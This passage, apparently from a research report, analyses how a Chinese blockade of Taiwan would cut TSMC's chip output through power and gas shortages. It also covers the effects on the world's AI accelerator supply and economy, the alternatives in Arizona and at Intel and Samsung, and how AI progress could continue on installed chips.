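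Taiwan's government might not keep giving TSMC priority for electricity throughout a long blockade. TSMC uses roughly 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity. If the supply fell to 40 percent of normal, meeting TSMC's full demand would take more than a fifth of it, and at 20 percent it would take nearly half. The government would struggle to justify that to people without power, especially if the finished chips were going abroad.

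### Chemicals and chips by air

The assumption about air transport is reasonable for a blockade limited to boarding ships, since chips are light and valuable and most already leave Taiwan by air. The assumption becomes doubtful once missiles are fired. Cancian considers even a military airlift impossible against full Chinese opposition. Aviation insurance also has a clause about war between major powers, so civilian flights could stop at the same time as shipping. In December 2025, a Chinese exercise disrupted the flights of more than 100,000 passengers even though no aircraft was attacked.

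Getting chemicals into Taiwan is harder than getting chips out, because many of the chemicals are too dangerous for ordinary air freight. Stockpiling has limits too, because some of them expire within about three months, according to a 2024 report in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. This would hardly matter in a total blockade, since the coal would run out first. It matters more in scenarios that are better for Taiwan, such as the convoy battles, where electricity is back to normal by week 13, about when some chemicals bought before the blockade would start to expire.

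Convoys could supply Taiwan's chip factories with the materials they need during a blockade if Taiwan planned for it. The convoys would leave from Japan, which makes many of the most specialized chipmaking materials, and a few containers on each convoy might be enough. If Japan stayed out of the conflict, the ships would have to load in Guam or Australia, and the chemicals would spend more of their short shelf life at sea.

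### Pressure short of a blockade

China could also pressure Taiwan while letting most ships through. In a quarantine like those in the 2024 CSIS study by Lin and colleagues, the power would stay on and the fabs would keep working as long as shipping companies accepted the inspections. China would mainly gain the ability to delay particular ships, and Taiwan stores so little gas that a two-week delay could be serious.

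Trade between China and Taiwan might also continue. China supplies 37 percent of Taiwan's non-energy imports, and trade experts told the CSIS designers that China would hurt itself by stopping the trade, partly because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips. China could keep receiving its usual chips by sea while other customers depended on any remaining flights.

FDD's exercise explored this kind of slow pressure. In the first scenario, the Chinese team quietly persuaded Qatar to delay gas shipments to Taiwan while leaving Japan's supply alone. The American team offered replacement gas in return for Taiwanese investment, and the players thought it could arrange the gas within 24 to 72 hours. The Taiwanese team warned foreign customers about chip shortages. The warning might have won American attention, but it risked making Taiwan look like an unreliable supplier.

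FDD expects the loss of gas alone to halve the grid's capacity and force Taiwan to choose between powering chipmakers and powering homes or hospitals. In the CSIS model, the same loss reduces electricity only to 73 percent, and the fabs keep running until the coal is gone. The CSIS figure includes emergency measures, such as diverting coal from factories to power stations, which probably explains part of the difference.

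The CSIS base case is becoming outdated. It includes Taiwan's last nuclear reactor, which closed in May 2025 as the designers were finishing their work. The designers estimate that the closure removes 6 percent of Taiwan's generating capacity. Subtracting six percentage points from the Zero Baseline would leave about 67 percent of normal electricity in week 3 and 18 percent in week 9. Gas now provides almost half of Taiwan's electricity, so Taiwan is already moving toward the greener version, in which chip production halves in week 3.

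In an August 2025 referendum, most voters supported restarting the reactor, but they made up less than the required quarter of the electorate. In November, the government accepted a finding by Taipower, the state electricity company, that a restart was feasible. Taipower expected the safety inspections to take one and a half to two years, so the reactor might be running again by 2028, the year in which the game is set.

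### The Hormuz disruption and the drills

Taiwan lost about a third of its LNG supply in March 2026, when war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers and Qatar stopped exporting. Several insurers cancelled their war-risk cover for the Gulf within days, and most shipowners stayed away, much as the CSIS experts had predicted for a blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan bought replacement gas from other countries and kept its fabs supplied.

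This is encouraging for the first FDD scenario because it suggests Taiwan can replace a major supplier if it is willing to pay. It is much weaker evidence about how Taiwan would fare in a blockade, when gas would be available but tankers wouldn't deliver it. Taiwan plans to raise its required gas reserve to 14 days in 2027, only two days more than it has at the start of the CSIS game.

In April 2025, Chinese forces simulated strikes on Taiwan's ports and energy facilities, particularly LNG terminals. In December, they rehearsed a blockade of Keelung and Kaohsiung, two of Taiwan's main ports. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* warns that Chinese bombing could also destroy fuel stockpiles, which the Zero Baseline leaves intact.

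In July 2025, Taiwan held a ten-day annual military exercise, its longest so far, alongside civil defense drills. Rehearsing a staged power cut to the fabs would be much harder, because even a practice run could ruin wafers.

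## How a stoppage would reach the world's AI chip supply

If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, the accelerators already installed around the world would keep training models and running them for users. Only the supply of new accelerators would end, and not immediately, because some are always on their way to customers.

Installed accelerators fail at a low rate. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia processors in 2024, faulty processors or memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a processor, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of them in a year. The actual loss would be lower because a restart fixes many faults.

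### From the last wafer to the last server

Bloomberg Economics, Bloomberg's research arm, expects a blockade to exhaust the world's chip inventories within weeks. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the company's October earnings call. But much of that is unfinished wafers, which a power failure would probably ruin. Customers seem to hold little. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company checks on the progress of AI data centers to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

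Suppose a blockade begins on January 3, 2028, and nothing gets through by sea. In the CSIS model, the fabs stop at the start of week 9, on February 28. A wafer takes about 13 weeks to make. The example assumes that packaging and testing an accelerator takes six weeks, that building it into a server and installing it takes six more, and that there are four weeks of stock outside Taiwan. It also assumes that the blockade ends after 20 weeks, on May 22, and that the fabs start new wafers immediately.

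| Event | Chips leave by air until the power fails | Exports stop on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Last accelerators leave Taiwan | February 28 | January 3 |
| Last new servers start work | May 8 | March 13 |
| Finished accelerators stranded in Taiwan | None | Up to eight weeks' output |
| Servers with stranded accelerators start work | Not applicable | From July 3 |
| Servers with chips from new wafers start work | November 13 | November 13 |

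If chips can leave by air, a 12-week shutdown causes a 27-week gap in new servers, because the fabs and packaging plants have to refill the pipeline (12 + 13 + 6 − 4 = 27). Wafers that were finished but not yet packaged would probably survive, so a few servers might arrive in August. The 27-week figure assumes that the fabs restart at once, which is optimistic. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if the fabs had stood idle.

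If a blockade stops exports on the first day, customers run out of chips eight weeks earlier than they would if exports continued while the fabs kept working. Those eight weeks of output are about 15 percent of a normal year's supply, and customers would still get them, but late. The packaging plants might stop before the eight weeks are over, because they need memory from South Korea and could use up their stock. An invasion would also stop exports on the first day, but it might destroy the stranded accelerators.

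### Fabs and packaging plants elsewhere

The most useful alternative to Taiwan is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. Its first fab has mass-produced 4-nanometer chips since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab makes processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. But TSMC sends every chip it makes in the United States to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. If a blockade started now, the fab could keep making processors, but nobody could turn them into accelerators.

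The table combines these reports with the equipment schedule in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Amkor is an American packaging company that will work for TSMC under a ten-year agreement.

| Arizona plant | Process or purpose | Latest status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometer | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
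| Third fab | 2-nanometer and its successor, A16 | Machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not specified | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth fab | Not specified | Construction began on December 4, 2026 | No date |
| Amkor packaging plant | Packaging and testing | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| TSMC packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Before 2029 |

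In the example above, the blockade would begin just as Amkor was starting production. If it began a year or two later, factories in Arizona might be able to make complete accelerators, provided the memory could still get there. All of this memory now comes from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, plans to start mass production at a packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028, but the plant will stack memory chips rather than make them.

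Packaging capacity outside Taiwan could be worth more to AI developers than another fab. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's main packaging method, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production (3- to 5-nanometer chips). That 12 percent share has probably grown, but it suggests that fabs elsewhere could cover much of AI's need for processors if phone and laptop makers gave up their production slots. Packaging has no comparable reserve to divert from other products. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging was so tight it was limiting customers' growth, and that TSMC would welcome help from competitors.

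Intel is one of those competitors. It does large-scale advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million of Google's AI processors in 2028. Intel also has a fab in Arizona that can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on its newest process, 18A. Tom's Hardware expects the share of working chips on those wafers to reach normal industry levels in early 2027. So far, Intel has used 18A mainly for its own computer and server processors.

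Samsung is in principle the most complete substitute for TSMC, because it can make processors, memory and advanced packages itself. It is also building a fab in Texas and agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla there. But it has struggled to match TSMC on the newest processes. Samsung's main plants are in South Korea and would keep working during a blockade limited to Taiwan, but Bloomberg Economics assumes in its war scenario that the fighting disrupts South Korean ports too.

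A chip company can't simply send its TSMC design to Samsung or Intel, because engineers lay out each chip for one manufacturer's process. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that buyers who switch to a different chip must also change their software and have their products recertified. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that choosing a new manufacturing partner, testing its technology, preparing capacity and reaching high volume takes about five years. Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and in a crisis customers would accept higher costs and more defective chips to switch sooner.

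Even a company using its own technology needs years to bring a new fab into production. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027. Once the machines are installed, qualifying the production lines and raising output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). There is also little spare capacity, since Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

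New construction won't end dependence on Taiwan soon. TSMC plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, and 张 reports that TSMC has added another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan to the plan. Once TSMC has built all the Arizona fabs it has announced, about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. Most of the rest will still be in Taiwan.

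### The RAND exercise

Martin and colleagues ran their 2022 exercise to find out how American officials and companies would handle such a shortage. Three teams represented the executive branch, Congress and industry. The organizers separated the teams to imitate the poor communication between these groups in real life, gave each team a list of possible responses, and then brought everyone together to compare decisions. The organizers announced what China, Taiwan and America's allies did, since no players represented them, and ruled out military responses.

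Both scenarios begin in 2025, when China demands unification, inspects all traffic to Taiwan and forbids Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States. In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan gives in after a year, China takes over working fabs, and skilled workers start to leave the island. On the American side, the government players wanted to protect American designs and limit Chinese influence. The industry players wanted to carry on as usual, and saw hasty action by their own government as a bigger risk than Chinese ownership of TSMC.

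In the contested scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to placate China by halting high-end chip exports to every country. China then cuts off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports, and chip production falls to zero. This time industry and government agreed. Companies wanted the government to decide who got the remaining chips, which Martin and colleagues describe as more interference than the United States has seen since World War II.

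Most players had not understood how much the economy depended on Taiwan. They first asked for more analysis, and some proposed stockpiling chips or recycling old ones. Martin and colleagues reject stockpiling because companies design high-end chips for particular products, so a processor for one company's watch is useless in another's. They estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's production, even with optimistic assumptions about machines, permits and workers. Without military action, the remaining choices were to accept China's demands or endure a long depression.

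The case against stockpiling is weaker for AI accelerators than for phone chips. Many companies can use the same Nvidia processor, so a government could buy a reserve and hand it out in a crisis. But the reserve would be expensive, because newer models soon outperform the stored ones, and it would take accelerators that customers want. The accelerators already in data centers are a more practical reserve. A government could order their owners to give computing time to the military or to essential services, much as the industry players wanted it to ration chips.

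### What the economic estimates count

The RAND exercise did not include a detailed economic analysis, but several organizations have estimated the damage to the world economy. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Most of that was revenue that companies would lose for lack of Taiwanese chips. Rhodium called this a minimum, because the estimate left out sanctions, any military response and many knock-on effects. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cost about $5 trillion and a war about $10 trillion. Bloomberg's figures are losses of gross domestic product (GDP), so they don't measure the same thing as Rhodium's.

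In its 2026 update, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. A blockade would cost 5.3 percent of GDP, which works out to about $5.9 trillion. Both figures assume the crisis lasts a full year, although Bloomberg Economics expects a real one to end sooner.

Economists usually trace such a shock with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables work well when demand falls. For example, they can estimate how much less steel carmakers will order if people buy fewer cars. But they understate the harm from a missing part, because they weight each part by its price. A carmaker that can't get a $20 chip can't sell a $40,000 car, but the tables count only the loss of a $20 part.

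Bloomberg Economics treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. In its blockade scenario, output therefore falls by 60 percent for advanced electronics and by 30 percent for cars and home electronics. In its war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips and shipping problems worsen the shortage, so production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for the other industries that use chips. Bloomberg Economics uses input-output tables only for the next step, to estimate how much business those industries' suppliers lose.

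The estimate also includes trade and financial losses. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops entirely, and fear in the financial markets rises about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When an industry loses both chips and export sales, the estimate includes only the larger loss, because adding both would count the same unsold products twice.

The golden-screw method is a big improvement, but it still spreads the shortage too evenly. It assumes that if 60 percent of advanced chips disappear, companies can make 40 percent of their products with the rest, but the remaining chips often can't replace the missing ones. Bloomberg's industry analysts expect Apple to lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales in a war, and the PC market to lose only 30 to 40 percent of its revenue because Intel makes most PC processors. AI accelerators are much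 closer to iPhones than to PCs in their dependence on Taiwan.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost over 15 percent of world GDP if all production that depends on chips stopped. Its main estimate also leaves out a possible collapse in AI investment, which could seriously hurt the United States because so much of its stock market and capital spending now depends on AI.

### Who would lose the most computing power

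A blockade or a war would hurt China's economy more than America's. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to reduce GDP by 8.9 percent in China and 3.2 percent in the United States, and a war to reduce it by 11 and 6.6 percent. But the United States would lose far more new computing power, because its AI companies depend on TSMC, while China gets a growing share of its accelerators from domestic designers that mostly use Chinese fabs.

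China starts far behind, however. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The size of the gap between the two countries can't be judged from two data centers, but the reasons Epoch gives apply to China as a whole.

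A stoppage would therefore shrink the American lead but would not soon end it. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 10 units of computing power and normally adds 10 a year, while China has 1 and adds 1 a year. After a year without a crisis, the totals are 20 and 2. If American growth stops and Chinese growth continues, the totals are 10 and 2, and the American lead falls from tenfold to fivefold. At that pace, China would catch up nine years after the stoppage began.

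Both assumptions about growth favor China. American companies would still get some chips from TSMC's Arizona plants, Intel and Samsung once packaging was available outside Taiwan. Chinese chipmakers rely on imported machines, spare parts and chemicals, which the United States and its allies would probably cut off. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies are well behind South Korean ones at making it. Bloomberg Economics expects that in a war Chinese manufacturers would be short of 30 percent of the chips they need, even if China kept its own chips at home.

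The losses would also be uneven within the United States. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own huge numbers of accelerators and could reserve them for their own products. AI developers that rent computing power would face higher prices, and those counting on data centers still under construction might get buildings without servers.

### How far AI could advance without new chips

AI would probably keep improving for some time on the chips already installed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

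Existing data centers can easily handle training on that scale. If 100,000 Blackwell processors each performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a little under half their rated speed, they would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than 12 days. A large developer could still train several such models after losing a year's supply of accelerators.

But developers need computing power for more than final training runs. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Recent algorithmic progress came while the supply of accelerators was growing quickly, so that progress might slow if the supply stopped. Customers would also compete with researchers for machines. More efficient models would ease that competition, but developers would probably have to ration access to their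 best models or run fewer experiments.

A stoppage of a few months would therefore limit how many people could use advanced AI more than it would limit how capable the best models became. If it lasted for years, research would probably suffer too, especially at companies without large data centers of their own.
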